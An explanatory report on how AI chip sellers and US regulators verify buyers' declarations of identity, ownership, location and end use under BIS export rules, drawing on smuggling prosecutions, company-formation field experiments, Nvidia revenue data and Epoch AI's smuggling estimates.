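# Verifying what AI developers and chip resellers say about who they are and how chips will be used

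## Who declares what in the AI chip supply chain

AI chips are processors used to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export, especially to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the restrictions under its Export Administration Regulations. Whether a shipment is allowed often depends on who the buyer is, who owns it, where it will install the chips and what it will run on them. The seller can seldom observe any of this itself, so it asks the buyer, who usually answers in writing. Data centers that rent out computing power, companies that sell access to AI models, and governments that license exports all depend on the same kind of answers.

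A declaration is a statement, signed or not, by a company or person about its identity, ownership, location or intended use. Verification means obtaining evidence that the declaring party does not control and that could show the declaration to be false. An inspector's visit to the hall where the buyer claims to have put the servers would provide such evidence, but the buyer's own brochure would not. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting only what determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. Few single checks meet that standard, but a check that falls well short of it can still be worth making.

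Avellar sorts the checks by whether they establish who the user is, where the chips are, or what the user does with them. Verifying one of these does not verify the others. For example, chips can be in the declared building, under the declared operator, and still be used full-time by a customer nobody declared.

The end user is the party that finally receives and uses the chips, as distinct from the reseller or agent who orders them. An end-use statement is the document in which a buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. Diversion means moving goods to a user, place or use other than the one on the declaration or license. A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if its records name someone else, and its ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the procedures a seller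 uses to establish who a customer is, who controls it and what it does. Device attestation is a cryptographically signed message from a chip that proves which device it is or what state it is in. Lawyers also use "attestation" for a buyer's signed promise, which is only a declaration.

### One order, from designer to developer

Suppose a company orders 100 AI servers with eight chips each. Practice varies by firm, and one firm may fill two roles, but the order will typically produce declarations like these.

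| Handover | Who declares what, to whom | Usual document | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer to server maker | The designer states the chip's performance and export classification; the server maker tells the designer which customers it is building for | Data sheet, purchase order | A laboratory, by measuring the chip; the designer, by asking the customers |
| Server maker to reseller | The reseller tells the server maker who the end user is and where the servers will go | Purchase order, end-use statement | The server maker, by contacting the end user |
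| Export from the United States | The exporter or its agent tells the government what the goods are, who will receive them and whether they need a license | Electronic export filing, license application | BIS and customs officers, by opening the shipment or visiting the recipient |
| Reseller to data center | The operator tells the reseller who owns it, where its halls are and what the servers are for | End-use statement, sales contract | The reseller, an auditor or BIS, by visiting the site |
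| Data center to renter | The renter tells the operator its identity, its parent company and its purpose | Rental contract, KYC file | The operator, from payment and usage records |
| Renter to AI developer | The developer tells the renter what it will train or run | Service terms, account registration | The renter and the operator, from their logs |

The description of the goods is the easiest declaration to test, since anyone with a sample and the right equipment can check it, but smugglers allegedly falsify it anyway. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's survey of recent prosecutions, covers Operation Gatekeeper, a case the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025. In that case, a smuggling network allegedly relabeled chips in American warehouses with a fictitious brand and described them as "adapters" or "contactor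 controllers". One defendant has pleaded guilty.

A reseller's statement is harder to test because it concerns somebody else. Under the definitions BIS applies, the purchaser is the person abroad who buys an item for delivery to the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives it. The two can be different companies, so a server maker may hold a signed statement about a data center it has never communicated with. Prosecutors in the case of Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, allege that the defendants wrote fake contracts so that chips bound for China appeared to have end users in Malaysia and Thailand.

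At the border, the exporter or a forwarding agent (the person in the United States who arranges the shipment) files the export information electronically. Entering "NLR" in that filing certifies that no license is required. In a routed export, the foreign buyer authorizes the forwarding agent, so the buyer's own agent makes the declaration to the government. That agent may also count as the exporter.

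Other parties can hold evidence that contradicts the paperwork. Prosecutors allege that the owners of ALX Solutions, a California company, named freight forwarders as the ultimate consignees of chips that went on to China. About $1 million allegedly came from a company in China, not from the end users on the documents. A bank handling such a payment could notice a mismatch that a seller would miss by reading only the end-use statement. ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, which examines whether goods went where the exporter declared.

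Someone could physically check where the chips are at each stage of the supply chain up to the data center. After that, a renter gets only remote access, using the chips over a network without ever taking possession of them. BIS long advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. But since November 19, 2026, a new rule has required licenses for some chips that serve such renters.

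Each party can more or less check its immediate neighbor. But a chip seller's legal position can depend on a party three or four steps away, about which it knows only what the parties in between passed along.

### What the seller knew, or took care not to know

A seller's responsibility for a customer's false statement depends largely on how US export rules define "knowledge". Several of these rules, including the catch-all controls on dangerous uses and users, apply only when the seller has knowledge. BIS's definition covers certainty about a circumstance and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them.

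As written, this standard concerns what the particular seller was aware of, not what a careful seller would have found out. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test to the definition, but as of August 2026 the older wording still stood. BIS now uses more of that wording. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software, in which BIS based its part of the case on what the company had reason to know as well as what it actually knew. Morrison Foerster breaks the sum into a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. The customer was a Chinese organization on the Entity List, BIS's list of parties subject to special license requirements.

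BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance sets out a procedure for applying the standard. The seller looks for red flags, which are warning signs it must resolve before going ahead. If it finds none, it may rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in its own filings, with no duty to "go behind" them unless a rule expressly requires more. If it finds one, it must inquire and then reconsider everything it has learned. The sale can go ahead if there is an innocent explanation. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the deal or give BIS the facts, for instance in a license application. If it ships anyway, it risks a finding that it had knowledge.

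BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer that turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. Another example, which closely fits the chip trade, is a distributor's order that leaves it unclear who will ultimately own or use advanced computing equipment.

A signed end-use statement therefore protects the seller only as long as nothing contradicts it. One red flag on the list is a customer declaring that it will not use the equipment to develop or produce advanced chips, when equipment of that type has hardly any other purpose. The customer's signature does not remove that flag. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from another law firm, Morgan Lewis, similarly concludes from recent enforcement that exporters should keep collecting certifications from buyers,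 but that these do not outweigh other signs that the certifications are false.

A seller also cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. BIS calls this self-blinding, and gives the example of a firm that has its salespeople tell customers not to discuss the actual end use. What one employee knows can also count as the firm's knowledge, so firms have reason to make sure salespeople's doubts reach someone with the authority to stop a shipment.

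The guidance concerns information that comes to the firm in the normal course of business. A seller who collects a statement, sees nothing odd and looks no further has usually done enough under the guidance. Anyone planning a diversion will try to produce an order with no red flags, which is easier when the seller ordinarily learns little about its customers. BIS partly closed this gap in May 2025 with a list of warning signs and due diligence steps specific to AI chips.

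### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

BIS now asks for much more than an end-use statement for some chips. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau, and only for chips with total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so a chip that performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.

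This rule treats a buyer's location and its ownership separately. A cloud company in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but its Singapore subsidiary, ordering the same chips, faces the presumption of denial because its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country (Macau or any member of BIS's Country Group D:5, which includes China). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirms that such companies need a license wherever they are located and dates the requirement to November 2023. The Singapore company therefore has a motive to misstate its parent.

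An applicant for case-by-case review must give BIS nine certifications, or commit to supplying them before export. The exporter makes all nine, but in several of them it passes on what it was told by the consignee, the company in China that receives the chips.

| What the exporter certifies | Source of the information | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units shipped to US customers; the chip's performance figures, with reasons for any change to them | Exporter | Own word for the shipments; **independent test** for the main performance figures |
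| Sufficient US supply, no delay to US orders, no diversion of chip-factory capacity from US customers | Exporter | Own word, with supporting data |
| Total TPP exported to China and Macau at most 50% of the total shipped to US customers for the same chip | Exporter | Own word, with supporting evidence |
| No military, military-intelligence or mass-destruction weapons use; no barred party in the deal or with remote access | Exporter, who depends on the consignee | Own word |
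| A description of the KYC procedures that keep barred parties from remote access | Consignee | Own word |
| A list of intended remote users located in, or with headquarters or an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela | Consignee, or another party with knowledge of the users | Own word |
| Where the recipient rents out computing: no barred users, no unauthorized transfer of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users, no remote access for barred parties to algorithms trained on them | Consignee, through the exporter | Own word |
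| Physical security at the consignee | Exporter, describing the consignee's site | Own word |
| Review of every shipment by a qualified laboratory before export | Third-party laboratory | **Independent test** |

The regulation requires the exporter to "verify" the facts for the certification on rented computing, but the exporter may do so "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". Verification can therefore mean asking the consignee and passing on the reply.

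The laboratory provides an outside check on the application. It must be headquartered in the United States, be free of control from restricted countries, test in the United States, hold no stake in any party to the deal and gain nothing from the export except its fee. It may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. It confirms that processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections to other devices do not exceed the figures in the application. The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, which is a common weakness of audits, but BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

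But the laboratory tests only the chip. It should catch an exporter who tries to ship something more powerful than the license allows. A chip that passes in an American laboratory will work the same for the declared cloud company as for a military institute that rents time from it, so the test can't show who the user is, where the chips end up or what they are used for. The application's only evidence on those questions is statements by interested parties, some of them second-hand.

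BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it deems appropriate, but it does not name a method or say how often it will check. It expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the application form would add 28.3 hours of work in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which can hardly include the inquiries needed to answer the questions. BIS would then have to check the answers, and Avellar describes the agency, as of July 2026, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. Avellar does not expect the $450 million that the administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 to close the gap. Avellar proposes that exporters and independent auditors do more of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

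## Why declared and registered data are often wrong

A seller checking a customer's statement usually starts by looking for the same information elsewhere, such as in a company register, a shipping record or another seller's customer file. Those records can be wrong too. Someone may have lied, or the register may accept filings without checking them. An entry may be out of date, or the person who made it may have had no direct knowledge of the facts. Even an accurate entry can mislead if it records something other than what the seller needs to know.

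The remedy depends on why the data are wrong. Asking a customer to update its details will correct an old address, but a smuggler will give the same false answer again.

### Deliberate falsehood

Prosecutors describe outright lies in the Janford and Hao Global cases, and resale prices in China suggest a motive. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of how many chips smugglers have moved to China, puts resale prices there at up to twice the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, about 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of around $50 million allegedly resold for more than $103 million.

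With that much money at stake, some errors will be lies, and a lie will usually be in whichever field decides whether the sale can go ahead, such as the end user, the destination or the ultimate parent. Typing mistakes are about as likely in one field as in another. So a file in which 19 of 20 entries check out is not 95% reliable for a seller's purposes, because a liar would have had no reason to falsify those 19.

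### Registers that record filings without checking them

Many governments require companies to name their beneficial owners in a register. Older registers listed at best the legal owner, who could be a nominee (someone who lends their name to the real owner). Over the past decade or so, the UK and the European Union promoted public registers of beneficial owners to close that gap. But *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the law required owners to declare themselves while the registers required no proof. The UK register, for example, accepted entries for "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven", and "Mr XXXXXX".

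Those entries are easy to spot, but an invented, ordinary name at a real address would have gone through the same process and looked like any other entry. When an end-use statement matches such a register, it shows only that the customer gave the same information to both the seller and the register.

Since November 2025, the UK register, Companies House, has required new directors and owners to verify their identity, with a year's transition for existing ones. This should stop people from registering under invented names. It does much less to stop nominees, who can pass the check with their own passports. The check confirms that the named person exists, but the filing is still Companies House's only evidence that this person controls the company.

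The US Corporate Transparency Act had required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes agency. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there. As a result, investigators can no longer expect to find an ownership report for a newly formed American reseller. Chip sellers could not search the database even before the change.

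### What company formation agents ask their customers

Owners often have a company formation agent, a business that sets up and sells companies, file the paperwork for them. A shell company, which has no substantive business of its own, costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. International anti-money-laundering standards require that such companies be traceable to their real owners, but in practice tracing the owner depends on whether the agent asked for identification.

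Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by posing as customers. In the first round, in 2010–11, they found 3,773 agents through web searches and sent 7,146 emails in the names of 21 fictitious consultants. Each email gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company (limited liability, lower taxes, confidentiality) and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and other details to make some look riskier than others. They approached each agent twice, at least three months apart, and followed up when an agent did not reply or did not answer the question about documents.

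They ran a second round in 2020–21 with slightly more than 5,400 emails. Findley and colleagues compare the two.

| Agent's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Required an authenticated copy of an identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Required a copy, but not an authenticated one | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Required no identity document | 8.7% | 10% |

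(The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.)

The last row looks small because most agents never answered. In the first round, 616 of the 2,781 replies, or 22%, offered a company without asking for any identification. Among the agents' offers alone, about 30% required no identification in the first round and about 40% in the second. The researchers calculate that a customer would have to approach, on average, 11 agents in the first round and 10 in the second before one offered an untraceable company, and a buyer could email that many in an afternoon.

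The results suggest that a decade of new ownership rules did not make untraceable companies much harder to buy. Whether the problem got worse is unclear. Some agents had closed and others had opened between the two searches, and the researchers, who searched more thoroughly the second time, call the comparison tentative.

Agents in offshore financial centers were stricter than those in the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, contrary to what most people would expect. In the first round, a customer seeking an anonymous company needed more than 25 approaches offshore but only about 10 in the OECD. Of 2,996 approaches to American agents, 78% got no reply. The 660 replies included 324 refusals, 62 requests for identification and 274 offers that required none, so more than four in five of the American offers came with no identity check. *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 1,639 incorporation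 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues, likewise found firms in OECD countries significantly less compliant than those in developing countries. Three of its four researchers also ran the experiments described above, so it is not a fully independent replication.

A seller cannot assume that agents look harder at suspicious customers. The American Journal of Political Science's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that emails hinting at terrorism received fewer offers of anonymous companies, but also fewer replies that followed the rules. Some agents seem to have dealt with the risk by not doing business, and few seem to have asked more questions. Offering to pay a premium reduced compliance.

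National rules are also a poor guide to an agent's behavior. Findley and colleagues compared their 2010–11 results with an index of each jurisdiction's laws on financial secrecy and money laundering. The index accounted for about a sixth of the variation in what agents did (r² = 0.17), though they call the relationship "relatively strong". The United States was the most important outlier among the major jurisdictions, with agents complying far less than its laws would suggest.

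These findings apply only partly to chip buyers. The experiments recorded what agents offered by email, and some agents might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The experimenters also posed as consultants and did not try to buy servers. But the weakness is the same in both settings. An agent who has seen no identification has only an owner's name that someone typed into an email. If the agent enters that name in a register, the register will list a properly formed company with a named owner, and the entry will not show that the agent saw no identification.

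### Information from someone who was not there

Like the formation agent, a reseller that reports its customer's plans can be completely honest and still wrong. The same is true of a freight forwarder that fills in an export filing from the buyer's instructions. Questioning the forwarder more closely will not help much, because those instructions are all the information it has.

Even a chip designer can be unsure where its chips end up. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, distributors and other intermediaries, who sell them on. In the quarter to October 26, 2025, Nvidia earned $13.8 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan. It estimated that 86% of the data-center revenue from these customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. That figure may well be right, but it is still an estimate, from a company with more information about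 the market than almost anyone else. Smaller sellers further down the chain will generally have less information.

A record is more reliable when the person who made the entry saw what it describes. A freight forwarder can confirm that it delivered 100 crates to a warehouse because its driver was there, but it usually cannot confirm that the warehouse's tenant will install the servers in its own data center.

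### Facts that change after someone records them

A correct entry can quickly become wrong when export rules change, even if nobody lies and the chip and the entry stay the same. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with earlier US export rules, and until April 2025 it could sell the chip there without a license. That month the US government told Nvidia that it needed one, and in August the government granted licenses for certain H20 products and customers. A reseller's product file that marked the H20 as exportable to China was therefore right in March, wrong in May, and by September wrong unless a license covered the particular customer.

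Ownership can change in the same way. Suppose a data-center company in Malaysia truthfully declares a Malaysian parent in January, and a group headquartered in China buys it in March. The seller's next shipment of advanced chips now needs a license because of the new parent. If the seller relies on the January statement, or on a register that the company has not yet updated, it will find the old parent and miss the license requirement. When a formation agent closes, there may also be nobody left to correct its customers' records. Mossack Fonseca, a large formation agent, closed between the two rounds of the experiment.

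End-use statements are also partly predictions, so they can become wrong after they are signed. A buyer can honestly intend to keep its servers and later decide to sell them when offered twice what it paid. Even a thorough check on the day of signature would not have revealed this. A seller can reduce the problem by dating each fact in its file and rechecking the important ones before every shipment, but that stops working after the last shipment, when the seller has less leverage over the buyer.

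### True answers to a different question

For several years, Nvidia's accounts broke down revenue by customers' billing addresses, which gave the impression that a large share of its products went to Singapore. In the fiscal year to January 26, 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, which was 18% of its total and more than it attributed to China. But according to a footnote, customers use Singapore to centralize their invoicing, and shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. At least $21 billion of the goods billed to Singapore therefore went somewhere else.

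Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue was still growing in 2025. The technology site Wccftech quotes Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July, in which Singapore accounted for 22% of revenue by billing address, including some from gaming products. The next quarter's table had no line for Singapore. Nvidia had started to classify revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which it considered a better picture of where its business came from.

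Nvidia also recalculated earlier periods, so readers can compare the two methods on the same sales. The table uses Nvidia's original filing for the quarter ending October 27, 2024, and the recalculated figures for that quarter, published a year later.

| Revenue, quarter to October 27, 2024 ($ billion) | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.8 | 19.6 |
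| Singapore | 7.7 | No separate line |
| China, including Hong Kong | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Taiwan | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Other | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Total | 35.1 | 35.1 |

Customers headquartered in Singapore must be included in the $1.1 billion under "Other", so at least $6.5 billion of the $7.7 billion billed to Singapore came from companies based elsewhere. Counting the same sales by customers' headquarters instead of billing location raises the figure for China by half, from $5.4 billion to $8.1 billion.

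That $2.7 billion difference does not necessarily reflect smuggling. Chinese companies could legally buy some Nvidia products at the time, including the H20, and a company can have its headquarters in one country, receive invoices in another and install equipment in a third. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location, and it had given a similar warning about billing addresses.

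The billing address mostly shows who pays. For export control, the headquarters figure is more useful for judging who controls the buyer, and the shipping figure is more useful for judging where the chips are. Neither is conclusive, because the customer in Nvidia's accounts may be a server maker and the shipping address may be a warehouse.

A correct register of legal owners can mislead in the same way if someone reads it as a list of beneficial owners. Looking up how a record defines its terms before comparing it with anything prevents these mistakes. A seller that compares a billing address with a delivery address, for example, may suspect an ordinary customer, or be reassured by a match that doesn't show where the servers will run.

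### Why copied records count only once

Suppose a company enters a false owner in its national register, and a commercial database copies the entry. The company gives the same name to a reseller, the reseller passes it to the server maker, and the exporter puts it in a license application. There are now five matching records, all based on the same person's claim. Exporters are usually allowed to repeat a customer's statements in their own filings, so even a government record can be a copy of that claim.

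Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Say that a seller thinks there is a 10% chance that the declared owner is false. It has a check that always passes a true declaration and passes a false one 20% of the time. If the declaration passes, the chance that it is false drops to:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 2.2%

If the declaration also passes a second check of the same quality, which relies on evidence unrelated to the first, the chance drops again:

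(0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20) ≈ 0.4%

If the second record is a copy of the first, though, the two will match whether or not the declaration is true, so the chance that the declaration is false stays at 2.2%. If the only check is a register that accepts any filing, that chance stays at the original 10%, however many databases have copied the entry.

Comparing copies is still worth a few minutes because it catches clerical errors and liars who give different accounts to different people. It cannot catch someone who tells the same lie consistently, as competent smugglers presumably do.

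So before counting a record as confirmation, the seller has to trace the information back to whoever first supplied it and find out what that person saw. The alleged payment from China in the ALX case would count as separate evidence, because the bank's record of it did not come from the end-use statement. A customer's bank account is much weaker evidence, because the bank may have relied on the same register and banks may not look much harder at riskier customers. In the field experiment *Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2025) approached banks as prospective customers and found that banks reacted only slightly to customers' links with riskier countries.

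### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

The closest available evidence of how often people falsify declarations is an estimate of how many chips have reached China illegally. Epoch AI puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3% of the world's.

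Epoch arrived at this by estimating the same quantity from two ends. At the export end, it used indictments and news reports to compile 12 alleged cases of diversion, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. Most of the allegations are unproven, so Epoch discounted them. It assumed that between half and all of the chips in the Super Micro case were diverted to China, and between none and all of the 50,000 apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centers. It then applied a general discount for inaccurate reporting and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

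In a rough version of the calculation, taking the midpoint for each of the two big cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and applying Epoch's typical 80% for the accuracy of reports reduces this to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. If they have found 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they have found 80%, it is 190,000. Epoch's simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 for this end and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been found.

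The detection rate is Epoch's educated guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. Reporters can find the sellers because selling the chips is legal within China and the sellers want customers. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the export end. Epoch acknowledges that averaging narrows the range and raises the median, so the combined range probably suggests more precision than the evidence supports.

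Two earlier estimates are broadly compatible with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drew partly on 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the report describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable. Its overall estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch modeled its gray-market calculation on the CNAS method and reused some of its assumptions. The three estimates overlap partly because of these shared inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

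This evidence gives reasonable grounds for believing that smuggling is large, but it is very little help in estimating what share of declarations are false, because Epoch counted chips and one declaration can cover any number of them. Smugglers could move 600,000 chips with 60 false end-use statements covering 10,000 chips each, or with 6,000 covering 100 each. A smuggled shipment might also involve a false statement at every handover, or none at all if the buyer's statement was true when signed and the buyer sold the servers later.

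Some false declarations would not affect Epoch's total, which excludes chips in data centers outside China that Chinese customers use over a network. A renter in Singapore that lied about its parent company, for example, would add nothing to the count. No one publishes the number of end-use statements that buyers sign each year, which is also needed to calculate what share of them are false.

The experiments with formation agents could produce a rate because the researchers knew how many emails they had sent. A comparable figure for chips would require checking a random sample of end-use statements through site visits. Checking only the suspicious statements would find more lies per visit but overstate how common lies are among all buyers.

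## Checking who the buyer is and who controls it

Chip sellers can investigate each company that wants to place an order. The official starting point is *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in May 2025. It contains 11 red flags and seven due diligence actions. BIS recommends the actions for new customers and for companies that rent out computing, especially outside a group of countries that are mostly US allies.

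The table sets BIS's advice beside a fuller procedure, in the order in which a seller would carry it out.

| Check | What the May 2025 guidance includes |
|---|---|
| Legal existence and age | Date of incorporation, for example after October 2022; a new customer's business license; no deliveries of advanced chips before October 2022, or a large increase since |
| Premises | A home address for an order too big for personal use; a virtual office, law office or shipping company as the end user; little or no online presence |
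| Directors and beneficial owners | The customer's ownership structure |
| Ultimate parent | Where the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents have their headquarters; a refusal to disclose this is a red flag |
| Control without a majority stake | Nothing specific |
| Restricted-party lists | An address that matches or resembles that of a listed party |
| Source of the money | Nothing |
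| Confirmation with the end user | The end user's name and address; a signed certification; a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there |

BIS also advises sellers to tell customers in advance that the chips need a license for restricted destinations. The other items in its guidance cover the data center's power and cooling, as well as the customers of computing providers.

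Many sellers first screen the customer's name against government lists. A quick screening at this stage does no harm, but the seller has to screen again after the ownership checks, because those checks produce most of the names worth screening.

### Age, business history and premises

The seller should get the company's entry directly from the official register rather than rely on a copy from the customer. The entry normally gives the legal name, registration number, date of incorporation and registered address. BIS draws attention to companies formed after October 2022 because the United States first restricted exports of these chips that month.

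A registered company may never have done any business. Smugglers can get around the date test by using an old company. Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global, a company near Houston, in November 2014, so it would have passed the test by almost eight years. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hao Global was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began to buy restricted chips.

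Tax returns, accounts and invoices are better evidence that a company does real business. American states generally don't publish private companies' accounts, so the seller has to ask the buyer for them and then call the accountant or a few past customers to confirm what the buyer provided.

Having no chip deliveries before October 2022 is a red flag that would have applied to Hao Global. It would also apply to almost every data-center company founded since, including honest ones, so it is weak evidence by itself. An honest new company should be able to support its account of its history with a lease, a financing agreement and employees whom someone can meet.

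The best way to check the buyer's premises is for the seller, or someone it hires locally, to visit them. Looking at photographs of the street, checking the building's tenant list and calling the landlord are cheaper substitutes. BIS also recommends comparing the English and non-English versions of the company's website, which requires someone who can read both.

A visitor to Hao Global's office would have found a vacant suite. But a smuggler expecting to make millions of dollars can afford to rent an office and hire a receptionist. Even a genuine office doesn't show where the servers will run, since a company's data center is usually in a different building.

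### Directors, owners and the parent company

The seller next needs the names of the directors, shareholders and beneficial owners. It can ask the buyer for an ownership chart and identity documents, and compare these with the company's filings. Register entries are often unverified, so a match is weak evidence. It can be more informative to check which other companies the directors are involved in. Someone who is a director of 200 unrelated companies is probably a nominee, though a nominee without such a history is much harder to spot.

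To find the ultimate parent, the seller works up the chain one company at a time, using the register of the country where each company was formed. It continues until it reaches a person, a government or a company that no one else controls. It should record the date and source of every link.

The best evidence of who controls a buyer often comes from the parent company. If a publicly traded company lists the buyer as a subsidiary in its audited annual report, the seller has evidence of ownership that didn't come from the buyer. The buyer's absence from the list proves less, since companies often leave out small subsidiaries.

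A sale of advanced AI chips needs a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so BIS treats it as a red flag when the seller cannot find out where the parent is headquartered.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The parent company's name matters as well as its location, because the parent may be on the Entity List. Historically, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new foreign subsidiary to place the order.

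BIS changed this with its affiliates rule (Federal Register, 2025), which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. It covers owners on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users, and some owners under Treasury sanctions.

In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers Company C, and the stricter of the two owners' license requirements applies. If Company C owns 50% of Company D, the rule covers Company D too, even though the listed companies' combined economic share of it is only 25%.

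BIS modeled the rule on one that the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has used for years. OFAC adds up the stakes of owners blocked under different sanctions programs, but according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it does not add a fully blocked owner's stake to that of an owner under lighter restrictions. BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners, whatever restrictions each is under.

The rule is also stricter about what exporters must know. BIS can hold them liable for an unlicensed shipment even if they did not know who owned the customer, so they have a duty to find out. If an exporter knows that a listed party has a stake in the customer but cannot determine how large it is, the exporter must resolve the question, get a license or find an exception that applies. BIS calls this situation Red Flag 29.

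### A stake held through two intermediaries

Suppose a company on the Entity List owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore and 49% of another in Dubai. The Singapore company owns 30% of the buyer, and the Dubai company owns 40%. Unconnected investors own the other 30% of the buyer and the rest of both holding companies.

One way to measure the listed company's interest is to multiply the stakes along each chain and add the results:

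(0.60 × 30%) + (0.49 × 40%) = 18% + 19.6% = 37.6%

This is its economic share of the buyer, but BIS calculates ownership differently. The law firm Baker McKenzie, citing BIS's published answers to exporters' questions, explains that the seller must check whether the rule covers each company in the chain before moving down to the next. An intermediary's whole stake counts if the rule covers that intermediary, and none of it counts otherwise.

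The listed company owns more than half of the Singapore company, so the Singapore company's entire 30% stake in the buyer counts. It owns less than half of the Dubai company, so none of the Dubai company's 40% stake counts. The total is 30%, so the rule does not cover the buyer.

Now suppose the listed company buys one more percentage point of the Dubai company.

| Method of counting | Listed company owns 49% of the Dubai company | Listed company owns 50% of the Dubai company |
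|---|---|---|
| Multiply along each chain, then add | 37.6%: outside | 38%: outside |
| Test each company, but take only the largest stake that counts | 30%: outside | 40%: outside |
| **Affiliates rule:** test each company, then add the stakes that count | 30%: outside | **70%: covered** |
| Older standard: restrict only the listed company and its branches | Outside | Outside |

The extra point raises the listed company's economic share of the buyer by only 0.4 points, but under the affiliates rule the stake that counts rises from 30% to 70%. A seller that keeps only a final percentage from a screening service could miss this. It needs the size of the stake at every level and a way to learn about small ownership changes in a company that isn't its customer.

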